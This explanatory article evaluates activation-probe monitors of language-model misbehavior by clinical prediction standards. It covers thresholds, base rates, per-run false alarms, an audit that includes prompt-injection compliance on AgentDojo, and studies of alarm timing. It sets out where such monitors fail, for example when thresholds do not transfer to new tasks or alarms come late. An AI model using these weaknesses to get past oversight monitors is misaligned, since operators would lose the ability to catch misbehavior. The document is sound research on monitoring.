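# Validating activation-based early warnings of model misbehavior by the standards of clinical prediction

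## What is an activation-based early warning, and what does medicine ask of a risk predictor?

An activation-based early warning is a signal, computed from a language model's activations as it runs, that the model is likely to misbehave later. Misbehavior means whatever harmful or unwanted behavior a given study tries to predict, such as lying to a user or deleting files against instructions. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Researchers collect activations from cases that ended badly and cases that ended well, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. A probe whose score is used as a forecast is a predictor. If the score rises before the harm occurs, an operator could stop the model or hand the task to a person.

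Medicine has long used tools of this type. A clinical prediction model combines facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results, into an estimated risk that guides a decision. Many of these models looked excellent in their first study but did much worse on later patients, so medical statisticians developed a sequence of tests.

Companies already use probes outside research, which makes those tests somewhat urgent. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring system. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the misuse probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

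### From activation to alarm

The simplest probe is linear. It has one weight for each entry of the activation vector, plus a constant called the bias. For an activation x with d entries, the probe computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and then squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a large positive z gives a score near 1, and a large negative z gives a score near 0. Training adjusts the weights and the bias until the scores are high for cases labeled bad and low for the others.

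Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. With weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2 and a bias of −1.4, a token with activation (1.0, 2.0, 0.5) gives z = 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.6 − 1.4 = −1.0 and a score of 0.27. A later token with activation (2.0, 0.5, 1.5) gives z = 1.75 and a score of 0.85. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.8, the second token raises an alarm.

Whether the monitor raises an alarm also depends on how the probe's designer chooses to combine tokens. Averaging z over the two tokens gives 0.375, which corresponds to a score of 0.59 and no alarm. Taking the highest-scoring token gives a score of 0.85 and an alarm. Kramár and colleagues use a version of the maximum in one of their designs because averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. The choice is tied to the unit of analysis, which is what counts as one case: a token, an action,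 a response, a whole run or a task. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per token can raise false alarms in far more than 1% of runs, because a run contains many tokens.

Probes are attractive largely because they require little extra computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own small calculation.

### Diagnosis and prognosis

Medicine distinguishes diagnosis from prognosis, which machine learning tends to conflate. The reporting guideline TRIPOD (*Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*) defines diagnosis as estimating whether a condition is present at the moment of prediction, and prognosis as estimating whether an event will occur within a certain time. A companion guideline for systematic reviews, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models for individual prognosis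 or diagnosis*, includes examples of both. The Wells' score estimates the risk that a patient with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein has one, and QRISK3 estimates the risk that a person will develop cardiovascular disease within ten years.

In machine learning, by contrast, the outcome a model "predicts" can be a present characteristic that nobody has observed yet, rather than a future event, as *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* points out. So a researcher can correctly write that a probe "predicts deception" when it classifies sentences that are already deceptive.

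An "early warning" is a prognostic claim, because the alarm must come before onset, the token or action at which the misbehavior begins. Steyerberg, Moons and colleagues (2013) write in *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* that a prognostic model has to specify a startpoint, an endpoint, and the period within which the endpoint may occur. For an AI agent, the startpoint might be its fifth action, the endpoint the deletion of a log that it had orders to keep, and the period the next twenty actions. The period is easy to forget, but without it, a probe that raises an alarm on everything can count as right whenever something eventually goes wrong.

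Diagnostic probes are useful too. Google's Gemini probes are diagnostic because they classify a prompt the user has already sent. But success at diagnosis is weak evidence of success at prognosis. For example, a radiologist who can find a tumor on a scan has not shown that they can predict which healthy patients will have one in ten years.

### A running example

Suppose a company runs an AI agent 100,000 times, and the agent misbehaves in 100 of those runs. A probe scores every run before any misbehavior begins. It raises an alarm on 80% of the runs with misbehavior and 1% of the runs without it.

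| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Well-behaved runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases in which the misbehavior occurs: 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The detection rate (sensitivity, or true positive rate) is the share of misbehaving cases that raise an alarm, here 80%. The false-alarm rate (false positive rate) is the share of well-behaved cases that raise one, here 1%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that real misbehavior follows: 80 out of 1,079, or 7.4%. More than nine alarms in ten are false, even though the probe is wrong about only one well-behaved run in a hundred. In general,

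positive predictive value = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The detection rate is the share of misbehaving runs that trigger an alarm, but an operator who sees an alarm doesn't yet know how the run will end. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are followed by misbehavior, is therefore more useful for deciding what to do next. At a value of 7.4%, an alarm raises the chance of misbehavior from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 13. That may well justify a quick check but probably doesn't justify shutting the agent down.

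AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random misbehaving case scores higher than a random well-behaved one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The example contains 100 × 99,900 = 9,990,000 such pairs. The 80 detected runs all score higher than the 98,901 well-behaved runs that raised no alarm, so the probe ranks at least 79.2% of the pairs correctly. The 20 missed runs all score lower than the 999 false alarms, so it ranks at least 0.2% incorrectly. The table doesn't show how the remaining pairs are ranked, so the same detection and false-alarm rates are compatible with an AUROC anywhere between 0.79 and 0.998.

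### The stages of clinical validation

Steyerberg and colleagues divide research on a prognostic model into three stages: development (including internal validation), external validation, and studies of the model's impact on practice.

Internal validation is needed because a model almost always appears to perform better on the data used to build it than on new data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* with the records of 20,207 trauma patients. They built models to predict death in hospital from four real predictors and ten noise variables, using samples of different sizes, and tested each model on the same sample used to build it. The AUROC was 0.815 with all the data, but ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 in small samples. A linear probe can have thousands of weights, far more than the fourteen predictors in these models.

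Machine learning researchers usually set aside a random part of the data for testing. Collins and colleagues prefer resampling methods such as cross-validation, in which each portion of the data serves in turn as the test set. In a small dataset, a single random split leaves too little data for either training or testing. In a very large one, it adds almost no information, and a researcher can keep re-splitting a dataset of any size until the result looks good. They also object to calling the held-out part "independent", since it comes from the same source as the rest. Testing a probe on a random fifth of a paper's own transcripts is therefore only internal validation.

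External validation means testing the finished predictor, unchanged, on data from a different source, such as another hospital or, for a probe, another set of tasks or another laboratory's agents. When the new data come from a later period or a later version of the monitored model, the test is a temporal validation. Collins and colleagues warn against calling a predictor "validated" even after such a test, because readers take the word as a seal of approval. Performance varies across places and periods, so a good result applies only to the setting tested, and the predictor has to be tested again elsewhere.

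An impact study compares outcomes with and without the predictor in use. In the STarT Back trial, which Steyerberg and colleagues describe, some patients with back pain received care matched to their predicted risk of disability, and others received the best care without matching. Disability fell further and costs were lower in the matched group. A predictor can pass every statistical test and still not improve outcomes, for instance because nobody acts on it.

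Medical prediction research often falls short of its own standards. Among 86 papers on prognostic models that leading general medical journals published from 2006 to 2009, Steyerberg and colleagues counted 61 that developed a model, 21 that reported an external validation and two that analyzed impact. A keyword search in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* found 4,354 publications on clinical prediction models in 2025, of which 13.9% described an attempt at external validation in the abstract. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models already in clinical use and found that only 27% had been externally validated. The fair benchmark for probes is what medical methodologists ask for, which is much more than the average medical paper delivers.

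### What to measure

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) sorts 32 performance measures into five domains. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version in 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. Its worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. The model was tested on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor.

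Discrimination is how well the score ranks cases with the event above cases without it, and ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as 23% more tumors were malignant than it predicted. Measures of overall performance combine discrimination and calibration in one number. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.

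Classification requires a threshold. At a threshold of 10% predicted risk, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumors and 164 of the 460 benign ones. Its false-alarm rate was 36%, far worse than the 1% in the running example, but 72% of the flagged women had cancer. The share of correct flags is higher than in the running example because the base rate was 49% among these women and is 0.1% among the agent runs.

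Clinical utility also accounts for how bad each kind of error is. Its usual measure is net benefit, which is the number of true alarms minus the weighted number of false alarms, divided by the number of cases. The weight is the odds of the threshold probability, the predicted risk at which the operator would be indifferent between acting and not acting. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so nine false alarms cancel one true alarm. ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44 at that threshold, and advanced surgery for every woman would have had 0.43. That difference is much smaller than one might expect from an AUROC of 0.91.

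Van Calster and colleagues call four items essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with decision curve analysis (which plots net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds), and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome group. They consider detection rates and predictive values optional, for description only.

Plain accuracy is missing from the list. One reason is that, in the running example, the probe is right on 98.98% of the runs, while a rule that never raises an alarm is right on about 99.9%. A deeper objection is that accuracy is usually not "proper". A measure is proper if no set of probabilities can score better on average than the correct ones. Suppose 1,000 runs each carry a true risk of 20%, and an operator acts at 10%. A predictor that correctly outputs 20% raises an alarm on every run and is right on about 200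 of them. A predictor that wrongly outputs 5% raises none and is right on about 800, so it has the higher accuracy. It has the worse Brier score, where lower is better, averaging 0.18 against 0.16 for the correct predictor.

This happens with real data too. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities to fit the new patients, every strictly proper measure improved, but most summary measures of classification got worse. F1, a popular score in machine learning that combines the detection rate with the positive predictive value, was the only one of the 32 measures to fail both their criteria. It is improper, and it mixes statistical performance with usefulness without properly accounting for the consequences of errors.

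AUROC is an acceptable measure, but it depends only on how the predictions are ranked. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged while making the probabilities useless for decisions. Some researchers call AUROC misleading for rare events and recommend the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against detection rate. Van Calster and colleagues reject this. They argue that the precision-recall measure mixes how rare the event is in the population with how much an error matters to the decision, and that it ignores true negatives, the cases where a warning correctly doesn't fire. Their argument assumes that one can count true negatives sensibly, which is easy for whole runs and less clear for single tokens.

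On their account, no AUROC threshold makes a predictor "useful". In *Beyond AUC*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2026) draw the practical conclusion for cancer doctors that a model with a high AUROC but poor calibration and no net benefit is not ready for the clinic.

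## What does a high AUROC leave out?

Researchers usually summarize an activation probe by its AUROC. But an operator who uses the probe as an alarm has to choose one threshold, and the alarm's usefulness depends on that threshold, the base rate of misbehavior, and how much each false alarm interrupts tasks or takes up reviewers' time. AUROC doesn't account for any of these, so a probe can have an excellent AUROC and be useless as an alarm.

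### An average over every threshold

Lowering a threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The ROC curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, rewrites that area in a way that makes its contents easier to see. For each threshold, take the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, a difference that statisticians call the Youden index. It is 0 for a threshold that does no better than flagging cases at random, and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly. Then

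AUROC = ½ + the average Youden index

where the average runs over the share of cases flagged, and every share counts equally. Flagging the top 10% of cases has the same weight as flagging the top 20% or the top 90%.

In the running example of 100,000 agent runs, the probe flags 1,079 runs, or about 1.1%. Suppose the company has enough reviewers to check 2% of its runs. The thresholds it could use then cover only 2% of the range that AUROC averages over. The other 98% consists of thresholds nobody would use, such as one that sends 40,000 runs to review.

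A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no misbehavior at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 5% of well-behaved runs score higher than every misbehaving run, and the other 95% score lower than every misbehaving run. A random misbehaving run then scores higher than a random well-behaved one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But any threshold strict enough to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% catches no misbehaving runs. A lower threshold can catch all of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

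Real detectors can come close to this. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines detectors that use a model's internal states to recognize jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, the detection rate was 11.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a false-alarm rate of 7.6%. That 2.2-point difference in false alarms is small, because if an operator sets a threshold using 200 well-behaved cases, the standard error on a 5% false-alarm rate is about 1.5 points. For the same family of attacks on another model, Mistral, detection ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which reference examples the researchers happened to draw, while the AUROC stayed fairly stable.

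AUROC also behaves oddly when used to compare two probes. Because their scores are distributed differently, flagging the top 10% of runs may mean flagging everything above a 3% risk with one probe and everything above a 0.5% risk with the other. The statistician David Hand therefore objected in 2009 that AUROC, if read as an average over how serious errors might be, applies a different set of weights to errors for each model. Baranovski accepts this but points out that AUROC treats all models alike if read simply as a measure of ranking.

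### The base rate

AUROC compares the scores of misbehaving and well-behaved runs in pairs, so it doesn't reflect how rare misbehavior is. The probe in the running example has an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If the distribution of scores within each group stays the same, 90% of its alarms are right when one run in ten misbehaves, 7.4% when one in a thousand does, and 0.8% when one in ten thousand does. The AUROC is the same in all three cases. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives similar figures for tools that assess a person's risk of violence. With an AUROC of about 0.70, roughly 70% of "high-risk" flags are right when half the people go on to be violent, but about 10% are right when 3% do.

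The same problem arises with hospital early warning scores, which alert staff that an inpatient may be about to deteriorate. Deterioration occurs on about 2% of patient-days. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) compares two hypothetical scores. (The C-statistic is another name for AUROC.) The first has an AUROC of 0.93. At its best usable threshold, it detects 85% of deteriorations, and about 11% of its alerts are right. The second has an AUROC of 0.88, but it can detect 70% of deteriorations with 30% of its alerts right. Staff would have to examine nine patients for each real deterioration with the first score and about three with the second. Romero-Brufau and colleagues consider the second more manageable. One could disagree, since it misses more patients, but the AUROCs alone don't show this tradeoff.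 They recommend reporting the detection rate at each usable threshold, together with the positive predictive value or the number of alerts.

Van Calster and colleagues defend AUROC even for rare events, but only as a measure of discrimination. The two groups therefore agree that AUROC isn't enough to decide whether a hospital should use a model.

Whether AUROC is the right measure for a probe therefore depends on the claim being made. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests how well a linear boundary can separate truthful from deceptive states inside a model. It uses AUROC as its main measure for that reason and leaves limits on false alarms to future work. This seems fine for a study of how models represent lying, but a probe offered as a warning system needs more than a high AUROC. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also reports the detection rate at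 a 1% false-alarm rate, and notes that this can matter more than AUROC where monitoring is costly. Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high when misbehavior is as rare as in the running example.

### Counting alarms per action, per run or per task

A false-alarm rate of 5% means little until one knows what it is 5% of. Suppose a probe scores an agent before each of ten actions, and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless actions. If the errors are independent, a harmless run gets through all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599. The false-alarm rate per run is therefore

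1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%

If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate per action and its errors are independent, 64.2% of harmless twenty-action runs would be expected to contain at least one false alarm. To keep the rate per run at 5% over ten actions, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per action.

Errors within a run are probably not independent, because the activations come from the same task and largely the same text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives bounds on the false alarm rate per run that hold whether or not the errors are independent. Suppose each run has ten actions and the false alarm rate per action is 5%. If a run that triggers one false alarm always triggers all ten, the rate per run is 5%. If no run ever triggers more than one, the rate is 10 × 5% = 50%. The actual rate lies somewhere in this range, and researchers can estimate it only by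 grouping the actions by run, however many actions they test.

Differences in run length can also inflate AUROC when each run is ranked by its highest score, because longer runs have more chances to score high. Suppose a probe's scores are pure noise, misbehaving runs last twenty steps, and well-behaved runs last ten. In a pair with one run of each kind, the highest of the thirty scores is equally likely to fall on any step. It therefore belongs to the misbehaving run two times out of three, which gives the probe an AUROC of 0.67.

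A recent study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how much the unit of analysis matters. The Epic Sepsis Model is part of a widely used electronic record system and computes a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. The model ran without showing clinicians its scores.

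They first analyzed the data per stay, as clinical studies usually do. For a patient who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for any other patient, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, and at the threshold the vendor recommended for a first evaluation, the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Then they analyzed the same stays per prediction. For every hour from the second onward, they took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The average AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

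Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method overstates the model's performance. It uses the time of sepsis onset to choose which scores count, and it ignores any false alerts that a sepsis patient triggered earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also had less time to trigger a false alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Part of the gap, however, arises because the two methods measure different things. An alert twelve hours before onset counts as false under an eight-hour limit, and sepsis is much rarer in any one eight-hour window than over a whole stay. The 0.62 is also an average of separate AUROCs for each hour after admission, so it compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay, which may lower it. The fall in AUROC was smaller at the four health systems studied in *Multicenter Prospective Validation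 of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), but there too only 2 to 4% of individual positive predictions were followed by sepsis within four hours.

Hospitals often mute alerts for a while after one fires, to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC per prediction dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think early false alerts silenced later alerts in patients who were about to develop sepsis. An operator who mutes a probe after its first alarm in a run could have the same problem.

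Whether to evaluate alarms per run or per message depends on what an alarm does. If an alarm stops an agent for good, only the first alarm in a run matters, so the run is the natural unit. If every alarm sends a message to a reviewer, the reviewer's workload depends on the number of messages. In both cases, the comparison is fair only if well-behaved and misbehaving runs have the same time limits.

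Some monitors already set their thresholds by the false alarm rate over a whole output or run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) counts a safe output as a false alarm if the score crosses the threshold at any step, and uses labeled outputs to set a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate within a chosen limit. The rate stayed within that limit in tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents through the text record of their actions and counts the share of successful runs that trigger any alert. With a threshold intended to flag 10% of successful runs, its monitor detected between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Neither monitor depends on activations, but researchers could set a probe's threshold in the same way.

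### Gao's audit of four activation monitors

Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, applied the standards of clinical prediction to activation probes in four settings and distinguished three levels of claim. A good AUROC supports only the lowest, "representation accessibility", which means that a probe fixed in advance ranks new cases well. For "restricted predictive value", the probe must also improve on a competent predictor that uses only the information visible at the same moment, such as the text so far. "Alarm-policy validity" requires a threshold set on separate data, a false-alarm rate that carries over to the test data, enough misbehaving cases to measure detection, and a statement of how serious errors would be.

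The four settings differ in what the probe predicts and in what counts as one case:

- In Models Under Pressure, the probe classifies a user's input as high-stakes or not. Each input is one case. This is diagnosis.
- In LASR, the probe predicts whether the model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model has written anything. Each request is one case.
- AgentDojo is a simulated environment in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads through its tools. The probe scores a Qwen2.5-7B agent just after it has read a planted instruction and predicts whether it will carry the instruction out. The agent attempts each task ten times, and the ten attempts together are one case.
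- In ST-WebAgentBench, the probe scores a browser agent before each action and predicts whether the agent will fail its task. One case is a task template, which can cover several runs.

Gao set thresholds for two false-alarm budgets, at most 5% and at most 10% of cases. On AgentDojo, for example, Gao reserved 100 cases with at least one harmless attempt and took the highest score among the harmless attempts in each. The threshold for the 5% budget was the second-highest of these 100 values, and the one for the 10% budget was the fifth-highest. Only one reserved case exceeds the first threshold. It has to be this strict because a threshold that exactly five cases exceeded would go over budget on new cases about half the time. Gao's rule gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate stays within budget, provided the new cases come from the same distribution. Gao then applied the thresholds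 unchanged to the test cases.

On AgentDojo, one case can contain both harmless attempts and attempts that carry out the attack. Such a case counts toward both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. It is a false alarm if any harmless attempt crosses the threshold, and a detection if any harmful attempt does. In the test, 75 cases had at least one harmless attempt, 38 had at least one harmful attempt, and 31 had both.

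In the table, a "joint" monitor combines activations with a predictor based on visible information.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Detection, 5% budget | Actual false alarms | Detection, 10% budget | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, activations at last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
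| AgentDojo, activations averaged over tokens | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

Before looking at these rates, Gao required a detection rate of at least 80% at both budgets, and no monitor achieved it. The project chose the 80% threshold itself, and another operator might accept less, so the reasons for the shortfall are more informative than the shortfall itself.

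On Models Under Pressure, the probe had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% against a budget of 5%. Gao had just 69 cases for setting the threshold and had to set it cautiously, so some of the missed inputs reflect the strict threshold more than a weak probe. On LASR, by contrast, Gao had 372 cases and also tried a looser threshold for the activation probe, without the 95% guarantee. At the 5% level, the probe still detected only about 75% of refusals, because too many of the requests that the model answered had scores as high as those it refused.

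The most striking mismatch was on AgentDojo, where the monitor that averages activations over tokens had an AUROC of 0.922 but, at the 5% budget, caught none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt. The AUROC is calculated over single attempts, while the detection rate is calculated over cases of up to ten attempts. Part of the gap comes from the compounding described above, since one high-scoring harmless attempt is enough to raise the score of a whole case.

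The other AgentDojo monitors failed differently, by raising more false alarms than intended. With thresholds meant for a 10% false-alarm rate, the monitor using the last token's activations had a rate of 18.7% and the joint monitor 20.0%. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the reserved ones, a rate of at least 18.7% would have had a probability of about 0.2%. The test used different user tasks from the same benchmark, and that was apparently enough to invalidate the threshold. The few correct alarms at the 5% false-alarm limit all came from one of the four task groups, the one built around the chat program Slack.

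The severity of this problem depends partly on counting ten attempts as one case. A later reanalysis used one attempt per case and a new threshold. The joint monitor then had a false-alarm rate of 11.8% at the 10% budget and caught 9 of 14 harmful cases. That result is more relevant to a company whose agent never retries a task, although 14 harmful cases is a very small sample.

ST-WebAgentBench yielded no detection rate. It had only 23 well-behaved cases for setting a threshold, too few for either false-alarm budget, so the monitor raised no alarms. Its false-alarm rate was therefore zero, which Gao rightly does not report as a success.

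In an exploratory test, Gao retrained the LASR probe to optimize partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the ROC curve with false-alarm rates between 0 and 10%. The full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing by full AUROC would have kept the original probe, which was worse at that limit. However, Gao had already seen the test results when trying this, and a separate version aimed at a 5% limit lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, so partial AUROC is hardly a reliable replacement. Van Calster and colleagues also reject it, arguing that a fixed false-alarm limit has no basis in decision theory because the tolerable rate depends on the base rate and the detection rate. In the running example, a 10% limit would allow 9,990 false alarms for at most 100 real ones.

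Gao acknowledges several limits to the audit. Both agent tests used a single layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. AgentDojo covered only one type of attack, and its 38 harmful cases fell short of the 40 Gao had required in advance. The other two settings were retrospective, since Gao had already seen earlier results on them. The four settings are also not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often probes fail. Even with only 38 cases, though, the averaging monitor's failure to catch any of them is hard to reconcile with a true detection rate above about 9%, if the cases are independent.

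In two settings, adding activations clearly improved on the predictor that used only visible information, so Gao does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general. At the 5% budget, detection rose from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR. Gao therefore places both at the second level of claim, and the two agent settings at the first. The two settings that improved are also the least like an early warning of misbehavior, since one classifies an input that has already arrived and the other forecasts a refusal.

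## Does the alarm come before the misbehavior or after it has begun?

A probe can have a high detection rate and few false alarms and still raise every alarm after the misbehavior has begun. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tasks for a monitor. Response classification assigns one label to a finished response. Failure detection raises an alarm while the failure is under way. Early warning raises an alarm before the failure begins, and is the only one of the three that lets an operator step in before the model has produced any of it.

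Many studies score a whole response by its highest-scoring token. This works for classification but ignores timing. Suppose a model begins to lie at token 400 of a 1,000-token response. One probe's score peaks at 0.9 at token 350, and another's peaks at 0.9 at token 900. Both probes score the response 0.9, so they are rated equally good, although only the first gave a warning. This method even favors late alarms, because misbehavior is usually easier to recognize once it has begun.

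Some studies that report timing measure it from an unhelpful point. PrefixGuard, the agent monitor described above, has labels only for whether a run failed, so it measures earliness from the end of the run. If an agent deletes a log at action 12 of 30 and the alarm comes at action 15, the alarm counts as 15 actions early, even though it came three actions after the deletion. The same question of what "early" is measured from arises for monitors said to give early signals of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded.

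### The PREWARN protocol

De Negri and colleagues propose a protocol called PREWARN, which requires an annotated onset for every failing response and a threshold fixed in advance at an error rate the operator accepts. They tried it on repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit.

Three open models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and medical reasoning. In the main test set, 3.2% of Apertus's responses, 7.8% of Llama's and 8.6% of Mistral's ended in a loop. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked its labels in the test data.

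The simplest probes use the activations of one layer. De Negri and colleagues trained them to give high scores from 256 tokens before the onset. Like Gao, they set each threshold on separate data to fit a false-alarm budget, here a limit on the share of healthy responses that raise any alarm. Besides the detection rate, they report three measures of timing:

- The early-warning rate is the share of alarms on looping responses that came before the onset, counting only the first alarm in each response.
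- The lead is the median distance in tokens between that first alarm and the onset.
- Warning coverage is the share of tokens flagged in the 256 tokens before the onset. A probe that flags tokens everywhere would also do well on this measure, so they compare it with the share flagged earlier in the same responses.

### What the probes could predict

AUROC was almost useless for telling good warnings from bad ones. One comparison monitor scores the last token of any response that reaches the length limit as 1 and every other token as 0. Its AUROC on Mistral was 0.9995, higher than any probe's, because every loop runs to the limit and very few healthy responses do. But its median alarm came 3,688 tokens after the loop began, and it never gave a warning. Even random scores had an AUROC of about 0.9, because looping responses are much longer.

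De Negri and colleagues also rearranged the scores of three Apertus probes. Shuffling the token scores within each response doesn't change the highest score, so the AUROC stays the same, but it put the first alarm before the onset in 95 to 96% of the loops that triggered an alarm. Keeping only the highest score in each response also preserved the AUROC, but the early-warning rate fell to 1 or 2%.

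The real probes fell in between. The table shows the early-warning rate and the lead at three false-alarm budgets.

| Model | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 43%, 38 tokens late | 66%, 172 tokens early | 75%, 253 tokens early |
| Llama | 18%, 250 tokens late | 59%, 137 tokens early | 72%, 368 tokens early |
| Mistral | 8%, 300 tokens late | 26%, 108 tokens late | 38%, 57 tokens late |

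At the 5% budget, the probes on Apertus and Llama warned before most loops. In the last 256 tokens before onset, they flagged about three times the share of tokens that they flagged earlier, which suggests that they were responding to signs of the approaching loop. The Mistral probe showed no such rise, so it is a poor early warning even though it detected 99% of loops. At the 1% budget, the median alarm was late on all three models.

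The Apertus test set had 116 loops and roughly 3,500 healthy responses. At the 5% budget, the probe raised alarms on all 116 loops, about 76 of them before the loop began, and on nearly 200 healthy responses. So about one alarm in four came before a loop began.

De Negri and colleagues conclude that none of their untrained comparison rules, which use only the text, its length or the model's confidence, warned much more often than random alarms. That conclusion depends on an early-warning rate that leaves out missed loops. Random alarms missed about two-thirds of the loops, while the better text rules missed few. Multiplying the early-warning rate by the detection rate gives the share of all loops that got an early warning. On Llama this share is 59% for the probe, 36% for the best text rule and 10% for random alarms. On Mistral the figures are 26%, 20% and 6%. The probe does best on both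 models, but on Mistral a rule that counts repeated phrases does nearly as well.

A more complex type of probe also trains small additions to the model's layers, which requires a second pass through those layers. On Apertus, this type of probe raised warning coverage from 19% to 52% at the same layer, but raised the early-warning rate only from 66% to 70%. Many of the additional flags were in responses that already had an early alarm.

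The simple probes gave fewer warnings on competitive programming and medical questions, two sources of prompts that were absent from their training data. The early-warning rate fell to 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral, and the median alarm was late on all three. The false-alarm rate also fell, to about 0.3%, so the thresholds were far stricter on these prompts than intended. The results look much like those for the 1% budget in the table. A threshold set on the new sources might therefore recover some of the lost warnings.

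### Where the onset is placed

De Negri and colleagues place the onset at the first token of the first loop, before any text has repeated, which makes it harder for an alarm to count as early. If they had placed the onset at the first repeated token, and each loop's first cycle were 150 tokens long, every alarm would come 150 tokens earlier relative to the onset. The same Mistral probe's median alarm would then come 42 tokens before the onset.

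Labeling errors have a similar effect. On the unfamiliar prompts, the Apertus probe's median alarm was 68 tokens early according to the AI judge's labels and 33 tokens late after human reviewers corrected them. The judge had placed some onsets hundreds of tokens too late, which made alarms raised during a loop look like warnings. That set had only about two dozen loops, so a few corrections could change the result.

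Response length also complicates the results. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could give some correct warnings just by responding to the length of the text. The probes did flag more tokens in healthy responses as those responses got longer.

Repetition is a failure rather than a harmful choice, since a model stuck in a loop isn't deceiving anyone or disobeying an instruction. De Negri and colleagues leave harmful content to later work, so their results don't show that probes can warn of lying or sabotage. Those behaviors also may not begin at an identifiable token.

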